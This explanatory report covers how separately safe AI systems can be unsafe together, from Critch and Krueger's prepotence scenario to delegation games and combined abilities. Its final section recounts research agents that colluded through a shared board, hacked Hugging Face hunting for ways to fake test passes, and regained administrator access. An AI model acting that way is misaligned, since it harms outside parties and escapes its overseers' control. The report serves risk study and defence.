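# When Competing Teams Build Powerful AI Without Coordinating: How Systems That Are Safe Alone Can Be Unsafe Together

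## What is the risk, and where does the idea come from?

Several teams around the world build powerful AI systems at the same time. Each team decides for itself what to release and tests mainly its own product. After release, the products copy from one another, share computers and markets, and react to what the others do. The result may be dangerous even though no team built anything dangerous. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave a simple example of how this could happen.

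Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine learning software. People can still stop the system because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm as open source. Group A's system learns about the algorithm and uses it to gain the missing ability, after which nobody can stop the system.

It is hard to say who made the mistake. People could still control Group A's system when Group A released it, and Group B released an algorithm that does nothing until someone runs it. Nobody tried to make the combination safe, because nobody was building it. Critch and Krueger add that some members of each group may have seen the danger but kept working on their products because their own group's incentives encouraged it.

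### Basic terms

In this report, a developer is a team or company that builds an AI system and decides on its release. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or messages. For example, an agent might repair software or negotiate a purchase. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Aggregate behaviour is what a set of interacting systems does as a whole, which may differ from what any of them does alone. For example, a traffic jam is aggregate behaviour that no driver intends.

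Critch and Krueger call the kind of system that Group A's turns into "prepotent". An AI system is prepotent if its release would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. The definition doesn't require human-level intelligence. A virus can kill a far more complex organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger think fast copying alone might also make an AI system prepotent, as might the ability to out-research the world's best scientists and engineers combined, or to persuade nations to hand over control.

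A prepotent system could in principle look after people well. Critch and Krueger call such a system misaligned only if humanity could not survive its effects. They chose extinction as the threshold because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on what counts as a lesser catastrophe, and they invite readers to apply the same reasoning to smaller harms.

Their definition of an "AI system" covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or the people behind them cooperate. Their definition of "deployment" includes the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. So Group A deploys a prepotent system on the day its product picks up Group B's algorithm, even though Group A does nothing that day.

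### Five ways to deploy a catastrophe

Critch and Krueger use a decision tree to sort the ways people could make the mistake of deploying a system that humanity cannot survive. The reader takes the tree's questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

1. Was there no single team primarily responsible for developing the technology? Then this is uncoordinated development.
2. Did the responsible team fail to recognise that its technology was prepotent, or would become so?
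3. Did the team recognise that, but fail to see that the technology was misaligned?
4. Did the team see both dangers, and the technology got out against its wishes, through an accident, a theft or the system's own doing?
5. If none of these, the team let it happen voluntarily, out of indifference to human survival, out of malice, or because confused moral arguments won it over.

Every question from question 2 onwards concerns what "the developers" knew and wanted, but in uncoordinated development there may be no such group. In a podcast interview the same year, Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained that asking whether a system does what its creators want requires first identifying the creators, and a loose collection of companies or countries may all have wanted different things. He thought that most of the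 likeliest risks belonged in this category, though this is one researcher's judgement and he offered no estimate to support it. He also said that these risks were hard to define and that he did not yet know how to solve them.

Three years later Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, drew a new tree with six branches, widened its scope from extinction to society-wide harm, and renamed the branch "diffusion of responsibility". They illustrated it with a story in which the systems combine gradually. Competing software companies sell tools that help managers run their firms. The tools get good enough to replace the managers, and then most of the staff. Automated firms prefer to trade with other automated firms, because those answer faster. In time a group of them in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing can meet all of one another's needs, and they no longer need people as workers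 or customers. Critch and Russell call this group a "production web". Many companies deployed its parts, but none deployed the whole. The web does great good at first, but later uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then people depend on it too heavily to switch it off easily.

### Why an unplanned result would probably be unsafe

Critch and Krueger argue that if two teams' work accidentally produces a prepotent system, it will probably make the Earth unlivable for people unless somebody has taken care to prevent that. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the whole Earth in ways that people cannot undo. They call their reasoning the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water and digestible food. They also need temperature, air pressure and radiation to stay within narrow limits, and many chemicals to stay out of what they breathe and drink. Machines need very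 little of this, and already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Any particular route to disaster may be unlikely, but there are many routes, changes compound over time, and breaching one condition is enough to make the Earth unlivable. In the interview, Critch compares possible futures to planets, most of which would kill a human visitor.

When teams develop AI without coordinating, nobody has taken care with the system that actually results, so Critch and Krueger conclude that it is "relatively likely" to be misaligned.

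Suppose, for illustration, that human survival depends on twenty conditions, and that an unstoppable system has a 10% chance of breaching each one, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty hold is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If the chance of breaching each condition is instead 0.1%, the chance that all twenty hold is about 98%. People are equally fragile in both cases, so the strength of the argument depends on how strongly the system tends to disrupt the conditions they need, which we can't learn from human biology.

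The argument's main assumption is that, without a joint safety effort, a prepotent system would bring about something like a random draw from all possible futures. Critch and Krueger do write of an "arbitrarily generated" system, but they also recognise that what matters is which systems people are likely to build, that safety work changes this, and that nobody has a theory good enough to quantify it.

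One reason for doubt is that nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Group A built its system to be useful to customers and presumably tried to keep it from harming them. Group B's algorithm adds an ability without necessarily changing what the system is for. Researchers have disputed the same step in a related debate about whether AI systems will deceive their makers to gain power. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, describes the worry that aligned goals are a narrow target in a very broad space of misaligned ones. The report adds that this space seems infinite, so one has to weigh the possibilities rather than count them. An essay written against it, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejects this style of reasoning altogether. It argues that, by the same logic, neural networks should nearly always memorise their training examples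 and fail on new ones, since far more possible networks do that than generalise well, yet in practice this rarely happens.

The objection damages only half of the fragility argument. Most conceivable states of the Earth would kill people, but that does not mean most of the likely ones would.

Still, the reply that developers aim for safe systems is weakest in a case like Group A's. Group A trained and tested its system without the new ability, and nobody checked whether the good behaviour carries over to a system that can do far more. Harmless purposes also often have harmful side effects, as when people burned coal for energy and warmed the planet. The argument therefore gives good reason to worry about an unstoppable system that no one has vetted, but no reason to think that separate releases are likely to add up to one.

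AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* raises a similar doubt about a related worry, that AI will trap competing parties in outcomes none of them wants. The article's contributors know of no case bad enough to threaten humanity's existence, and point out that advanced AI might ease such situations as well as worsen them. Critch told his interviewer that people who think prepotent AI is easy to align are confused, but acknowledged that he might be the one who was confused.

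Harms short of extinction do not depend on any of this. Two trading programs can wreck a market without touching anybody's oxygen supply.

### Carbon emissions and "AI pollution"

Critch and Krueger compare Groups A and B to countries that keep emitting carbon because each of them benefits from doing so, regardless of the emissions' combined effect. Economists call this an externality, a harm that someone's decision causes to others who have no say in it. In the interview, Critch gives the example of Alice, who drives to work and gets there on time. Her exhaust harms everybody, including her, and the total harm may well exceed what she gains. But her own share of the harm is tiny, so she drives.

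AI development builds up a public stock of algorithms and hardware that a person or system could combine into something dangerous. Critch and Krueger warn that if nobody assesses what the parts of that stock could do together, the world could accumulate "AI pollution".

The comparison fits the incentives better than it fits the mechanism. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming, and scientists can measure the total. Group B's algorithm might sit on a website for a year with no effect and then complete a dangerous system overnight. A country also knows when it is burning coal, but Group B may never have heard of Group A's system.

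### Races and misjudgements

This risk can arise without an AI race, though the two are easily confused. In a race, as Critch and Krueger describe it, two teams compete for the wealth or power that the better system would bring, and each takes effort away from safety to get ahead, even if it knows the dangers. They treat races as an underlying social condition that makes every kind of disastrous deployment more likely, including uncoordinated development. But Groups A and B need not be rivals. Both could work slowly and carefully, and Group A would still not know what Group B was about to publish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, also allows that researchers working independently might create a serious risk together even if none of them shows any particular human failing.

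The line between uncoordinated development and one team misjudging its own system is harder to draw. Critch and Krueger's category of unrecognised prepotence includes systems that become uncontrollable some time after release, to their developer's surprise, as Group A's system does. The example counts as uncoordinated development only because the question about responsibility comes first in the tree, and they answer it cautiously, writing that "one could argue" that neither group was solely responsible. One could also argue that Group A should never have let a powerful system freely take and use outside code.

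The two views lead to different remedies. If the fault is Group A's, Group A can fix it alone by restricting what its system may take in. If the fault lies between the groups, fixing it requires some knowledge of both the system and the algorithm, which neither group has alone.

### The situation in late 2026

In 2020 the example was entirely hypothetical, and Critch and Krueger wrote that AI systems were then too limited to threaten human existence. But they expected powerful systems to multiply. They reasoned that once a single system works well for a single user, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and other groups will want to reproduce what it can do.

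That part has come true. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, now offer agents that act for large numbers of users. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more and more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into outcomes nobody wants. An agent working in a shared codebase has to deal with whatever people and other agents have put there. Group A's system was in roughly the same position when it came across the algorithm.

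Public bodies have begun to treat this as a practical matter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sets out a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy several agents to test how those agents behave together, even if each has been judged safe on its own.

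In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) expect AI agents to interact with agents that other companies built to serve different interests, and they argue that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. Anthropic's experiments used only its own Claude models, so they did not test interactions between different companies' agents. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than the ones it tested.

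## Why does testing each system alone not show that they are safe together?

A developer learns from a safety test how a system behaves under the conditions the testers set up. If they chose those conditions well, the system should behave much the same after release, as long as its surroundings stay much the same. But when another team releases its own system, the first one starts to receive messages, prices, files or competition of a kind that wasn't in the tests, so its good results become weak evidence about what it will do.

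### The missing premise

Developers who rely on separate tests are in effect reasoning like this:

1. System A behaved safely in every environment its developer tested, none of which contained system B.
2. System B behaved safely in every environment its developer tested, none of which contained system A.
3. Therefore A and B are safe together.

Two systems can each be safe alone but unsafe together. Franco and Gershenson (2026) proved this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, using deliberately trivial agents. Sender 1 sends the number 1 to another agent and stops. Sender 2 does the same with the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives a 1, and otherwise does nothing. Receiver 2 runs the program only if it receives a 2. Each agent is harmless on its own, and so are Sender 1 with Receiver 2 and Sender 2 with Receiver 1. But when Sender 1 is paired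 with Receiver 1, the dangerous program runs.

Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. All four agents must be on it, because each belongs to one of the two harmless pairs. But then Sender 1 and Receiver 1 are both approved even though they are unsafe together, so no such list can exist. A cautious regulator could still ban every receiver, but that would also rule out many harmless pairs.

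Receiver 1 was arguably dangerous all along, and better testers would have sent it some numbers. Franco and Gershenson's second construction avoids this objection by splitting a dangerous program between two agents. One agent runs a program that scrambles its input and passes the result on. The other runs a program that unscrambles what it receives and finishes the job. Neither program is the dangerous one, whatever messages arrive, but running them in sequence has exactly the dangerous program's effect. Even a perfect monitor on each agent would let its half through. Both constructions prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, but they are contrived and don't show how often this would happen with real agents.

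Engineers nevertheless combine separately tested parts all the time. A kettle manufacturer doesn't test its kettles with every power station, because the grid keeps its voltage within a known range and the kettle draws no more than a known current. Separate tests can show that A and B are safe together if each is safe as long as its surroundings stay within certain limits, and each stays within the limits the other requires. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) traces it to work from 1983. It looks circular, since A stays within its limits only if B does, and B only if A does. The usual solution is to show that both start within their limits and that neither can be the first to leave them.

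AI developers can seldom state such limits. An agent that reads text can receive anything that anyone can write, and no unit like the volt measures how unusual a message is. Developers also can't easily guarantee what their own agents will do. Franco and Gershenson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will run a program of a given dangerous kind. If memory and running time are limited, such an algorithm exists, but the problem then belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. These results describe worst cases, and a particular agent may be much easier to check.

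The limits would also have to cover products that don't exist yet. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A would have had to assume that nobody would publish an algorithm that gave its system the ability it lacked, which nobody could guarantee.

A developer can easily state limits on how much an agent spends, how many messages it sends and which tools it can use. Other developers could rely on these limits, but they don't restrict what the messages contain.

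This problem predates AI agents. Software engineers call it feature interaction, which *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes as features that are valid on their own but behave incompatibly when combined. For example, one telephone feature might announce a second caller, while another forwards callers when the line is busy. Each works alone, but if a line has both, a second call triggers two conflicting responses.

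*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and treats the pattern of connections, meaning which agent receives messages from which and in what order, as the main factor in safety. That seems too strong, because replacing Receiver 1 with an agent that contains no dangerous program would remove the danger without changing the connections.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

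In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern in the prices.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be just barely the cheapest. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

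Either program would have passed a test against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival charges $40, profnath's program moves to $39.93 and bordeebook's to $50.82, and each stays there. Against each other they never settle, because each full round raises the price by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). From an assumed start of $100, the price reaches about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $125,000 after 30, and $23.4 million after 52. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. At one round a day, the climb from $100 would have begun a little over seven weeks earlier.

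The two multipliers closely reproduce the prices Eisen recorded. Starting from $1,730,045.91 and applying them in turn gives $3,536,674 at the fifth step, within $2 of the $3,536,675.57 he noted at the end of the next day. Eight more rounds come within about $50 of the peak. On 19 April profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. The drop alone would not have fixed the problem, because the same two multipliers would start the climb again.

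Suppose one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's. Each round then multiplies the price by *ab*. The price grows without limit if *ab* is above 1, stays the same if it is exactly 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. More sensible rules also add a fixed amount, such as the seller's costs. If profnath had charged $20 plus half of bordeebook's price, *ab* would have been 0.5 × 1.27, or about 0.64, and profnath's price would have settled at about $55. With such rules, prices settle whenever *a* and *b* are positive and their product is less than 1. A similar condition applies to systems with many participants, but it depends on how every participant responds to every other.

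The calculation is easy, but neither seller could work out the product of the two multipliers without knowing the other's rule. Bordeebook's 1.27 would never have driven prices up against a rival that undercut it by 22% or more, and profnath's 0.9983 would never have done so against a rival that matched profnath's price. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped both, and Eisen notes that neither had such a check. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses the case to teach students about "algorithmic collisions", says developers have a significant responsibility to build in ways to detect and damp them.

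### Five mechanisms

The price spiral is a feedback loop, but systems that are safe alone can cause harm together in at least four other ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures mainly by the agents' goals: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Sorting failures by mechanism is also useful because it shows what someone would have to change to prevent them.

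One system may supply what another lacks, as Group B's algorithm did for Group A's system. Spera models this with rules under which an agent needs two abilities at once to gain a third. If the third ability is forbidden and two agents each have a different one of the required abilities, neither can gain it alone, but together they can. Spera has a provisional patent on a checking method built on this model and acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades.

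Systems that are safe alone can be unsafe together if they follow incompatible conventions. Driving on the left is safe, and so is driving on the right, provided that everyone does the same. Similarly, two fleets of self-driving cars could each have a good rule for who goes first at a narrow bridge and still collide if their rules conflict, even though neither fleet has gained any new power.

In a **feedback loop**, each system's output becomes the other's input, and a small disturbance grows if the combined response is strong enough. Speed matters a great deal. Each round took the Amazon sellers a day, but trading programs can go through many rounds in a second, as they did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

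Systems can together overuse a shared resource even when each has its own limit. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service agents dealt with the same customer in turn. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company allowed a total of $40 per customer per quarter. The agents could look up earlier payments, but their combined payments still exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten AI models tested. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked the history less. After the researchers changed the workflow, the agents stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs, which used only one model. But a single company owned all these agents and the record of payments. Rival developers whose agents draw on the same water supply or computing network may have no common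 record to check.

**Correlated failure.** Suppose ten systems each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run on the same underlying model and share its flaw, the chance may be close to 1%. Testing each system alone would show the same 1% failure rate in both cases. Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models and many agents will run on similar ones. Interaction can also make agents more alike. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports correlated errors and converging preferences among interacting agents, and the remedies it tested did not work.

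The remedies can conflict. More variety among AI systems protects against correlated failure, but it also makes interacting systems more likely to have incompatible conventions.

### Delegation games

Even agents that do exactly what their principals want can leave those principals badly off. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) explain why mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to its own agent. Every combination of the agents' choices has one set of payoffs that the agents pursue and another that the principals receive. The principals' welfare is their average payoff.

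In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn, worth 6, or the beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants. The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3, even though neither car is faulty. If the cars had split up, the passengers would have averaged 4. That outcome is hard to reach because the passenger on the beachfront would get 2 instead of 3, and would want compensation or a turn on the autobahn next time.

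Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that affect how well the principals do, each measured from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its own principal's. They first rescale both sets of payoffs, since a change of units doesn't change what anyone prefers, and then measure the distance between them. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones 0.
- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to the best possible response to what the others are doing. An agent that gives up a tenth of the range open to it scores 0.9.
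- *Collective alignment* is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. Each agent is compared with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total, and agents with more at stake count for more.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents manage to do better than self-interest alone would guarantee, whether through communication, binding promises or shared norms. The baseline is the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own choice. If the agents make individual mistakes, the baseline is lower.

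The main result puts a ceiling on the principals' shortfall, which is the gap between the best average they could have had and the one they get. In simplified form:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + *r* × [cost of individual mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × cost of self-interest] + remainder

The misalignment term adds up how far each agent departs from its own principal, giving more weight to principals with more at stake. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The cost of self-interest is the gap between the agents' best possible average payoff and their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. The remainder arises when the agents, taken together, give some principals' interests too much weight and others' too little. It is zero if all the agents want the same thing, or if their stakes are proportional to their principals'.

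For the two cars, misalignment, individual mistakes and the remainder are all zero, and the loss from self-interest is 4 − 3 = 1. With no collective capability, the ceiling on the passengers' loss is 1, which equals their actual loss. The ceiling falls to zero with full collective capability.

On collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues prove that the gap between the average if everyone got their first choice and the best achievable average can be large only if the parties' preferences differ. If both passengers could have the autobahn to themselves, the average would be 6. No amount of skill would let the cars raise the average from 4 to 6, because both passengers want the same empty road.

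The losses can be far worse than in the traffic example. Suppose two agents each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both hold out, while an agent that holds out alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent does better by holding out, whatever the other does, so two perfectly aligned and rational agents end up with 1 apiece. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs. They also prove that in some games, tiny individual mistakes can move everyone from the ideal outcome almost to the worst one.

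The four measures are independent, meaning that one can fix any three and construct a game in which the fourth takes any value. So a developer that has established that its agent is aligned and competent has, in general, learned nothing about how well the agent will cooperate with others. Sourbut and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to estimate the measures from observations. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, and to estimate capability they needed to observe the agents both alone and together.

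They describe success on all four measures as necessary and sufficient for good outcomes in general. The ceiling supports "sufficient", except for the remainder. "Necessary" is less strictly true, because a bad score allows a large loss but principals may avoid it by luck.

The model also leaves out everyone except the principals, so two pricing agents that keep prices high for their shops would score well on cooperation, at their customers' expense. And it treats the agents' options as fixed, whereas Group A's trouble began when a new option appeared.

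### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a version of this argument decades before AI agents existed. He developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the theory rests on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that people should not build them if an accident would be extremely serious.

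AI systems from separate developers are complex in combination almost by definition, since nobody designed how they fit together. How tightly they are coupled varies, and the Amazon programs were coupled so loosely that a person could notice the problem and fix the price by hand. Perrow's theory therefore predicts that the worst trouble will occur where systems affect one another faster than people can follow, and that no amount of care by individual developers will prevent it.

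Perrow's theory also gives a reason to doubt added safeguards. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Similarly, an AI monitor is another system for the AI systems it watches to interact with. Still, calling something complex and tightly coupled doesn't show that it will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment has to say what the relevant interactions are.

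Other researchers were struck by how seldom some dangerous operations go wrong. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and the electrical grid, and called the successful operators high-reliability organisations. These organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, learn from near misses and let the people on the spot make decisions. The 2018 note argues that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as such an organisation. Critch and Krueger hope someone might one day turn these lessons into quantitative principles for powerful AI systems that serve many people.

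On this view, a developer with good habits should have few accidents with its own system. But these are habits of an organisation, and no organisation contains both Group A and Group B. If Group A has a near miss involving somebody else's algorithm, Group B has no particular reason to hear of it. Each group could be highly reliable while nobody is responsible for how their systems behave together. Reliability is also different from safety, and Dulac and colleagues criticise this school for confusing the two. The two Amazon programs caused a problem by following their rules perfectly every day.

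Dulac and colleagues think both schools overreach. They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. They also argue that the high-reliability researchers studied operations that were not tightly coupled and were run by people who knew almost everything technical about them. Few developers could claim to know that much about their own new AI agent, let alone another team's.

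Air traffic control is their main example. It divides the sky into sectors, restricts how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Competing airlines can share the sky without testing their aircraft against one another's because controllers hold each aircraft to limits that the others can rely on.

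## Can separately built systems combine into an ability that no team built?

A dangerous task usually needs several abilities, and a developer may truthfully report that its system lacks one of them. That report stops being reassuring once something else supplies the missing ability, as in the story of Groups A and B.

### How abilities combine

Hammond and colleagues give an example from chemistry. One narrow system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesises new chemicals. Joined into one automated workflow, they could repeatedly try compounds and learn from the results, and so design dangerous ones far beyond the reach of any single system. The table below fills in the example with four abilities, though the exact division of labour is invented.

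| Ability the task needs | Planning system | Prediction system | Automated laboratory | All three connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next experiment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Predict what an untested molecule will do | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make the molecule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the result | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Three developers could test these systems and each correctly find that its own cannot do the task. The combination works if the following things are true:

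1. The task needs a whole set of abilities, and no single system has them all.
2. Between them, the systems do have them all.
3. A channel carries one system's output to another in a form that the other can use.
4. A person, a program or one of the systems decides which part each of them does.

The channel between the systems need not have been set up to combine them. It may be an open release that anyone can build into something else, a tool that one company offers and another company's agent calls, a shared store where several systems read and write files, or a user who copies text from one window to another. The user knows what the pieces are for, but perhaps nobody does when the channel is an open release or a shared store.

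A rough calculation illustrates how much pooling can matter. Suppose a task needs four abilities, and each system has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. A single system has all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Three such systems together have all four about 59% of the time (0.875⁴), because the chance that all three lack a particular ability is only one in eight. If the three are copies of one model, the figure stays at 6%.

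This estimate is too high, since work can go wrong each time it passes from one system to another. Three handovers that each succeed 80% of the time would bring the 59% down to about 30%. Still, the effect is real. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that two models together succeeded 43% of the time at a harmful task, while each alone succeeded at most about 3% of the time.

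Hammond and colleagues distinguish new abilities from new goals. A group of systems might behave as if it were pursuing a goal that none of its members has. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that each only raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together shift users' political views. In early 2025, they said they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and such "emergent agency" was the only risk they discussed without a case study.

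Researchers have since worked on how to recognise such an ability. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers tests for whether a group of agents is more than a loose collection of individuals, and links good group performance to shared objectives combined with complementary contributions. It also says that more work is needed to establish when this happens. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a formal way to judge whether several agents act as if they were one agent with one goal, even if they affect one another only through a shared environment.

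### The OpenAI and Hugging Face events

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Some of the training tasks were impossible by mistake. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that, in one case, staff had forgotten to upload a file the task required. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many got their software from the same internal service. On 12 May, an agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the result an unintended message board.

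By early July, the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but the people leading the response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. On 8 July, agents in a new round of cybersecurity tests started another board. Many of them were stuck. The test set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

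METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the episode with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its systems and obtained some private data. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the tests were scored, so they could fake a pass. OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around, so their efforts did not improve their scores.

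The agents ran on different models. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork among other things, drove most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also used the board and repeated parts of the attack. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a third model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they used it to regain administrator access inside the company. Of these events, this one is most similar to what happened with Group A's system.

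Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, when the two companies compared findings. In a September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still described it as the most severe activity of this kind that it had identified from its models.

### Was this a combined ability, or just a lot of agents?

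Seven hundred agents can do more than one simply because there are more of them. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this kind of accumulation from emergent behaviour, and much of the activity on the board looks like accumulation. Most of the activity also came from copies of one model, which should gain nothing from pooling their abilities, by the calculation above.

But the calculation counts only skills, and agents with identical skills can still differ in what they have found out, what they can access and how much time they have left. On the board, one agent's discovery became available to all the others. OpenAI describes agents dividing up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some looking for passwords and other credentials, and others coordinating. An agent that has a working password and an agent that knows how to use it have different abilities in practice, even if they run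 on the same model.

METR also found agents cooperating in ways a lone agent could not. An agent working alone has little reason to try an experiment that is likely to ruin its run, because it would not be around to use what it learned. On the board, "recruiters" sought out agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try such experiments, and the rest of the group got the results. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar capability probably would not have reached alone.

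That judgement is uncertain. METR notes that, without further experiments, it is hard to tell how difficult the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents did not find the general method of cheating they were looking for during the period METR studied. They also interfered with one another, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. METR had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. However, certain experiments were impossible for a lone agent because of how they worked, and this conclusion does not depend on any estimate of difficulty.

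The evidence about goals is harder to interpret. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had drifted from their own task into work for the "swarm". Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

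Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks the group made matters worse, but points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. Anderson offers two descriptions of what happened. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. The numbers from the board fit both descriptions. Knowing how the same agents behave when they find the same opportunities but no messages from others would help tell the two apart.

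### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI's lasting changes include isolating its test environments more strictly to close the channel, so that a break-in at one shared service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. To detect when agents find another channel, it now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. This covers all training by reward and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents,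 and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It expects staff on duty to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

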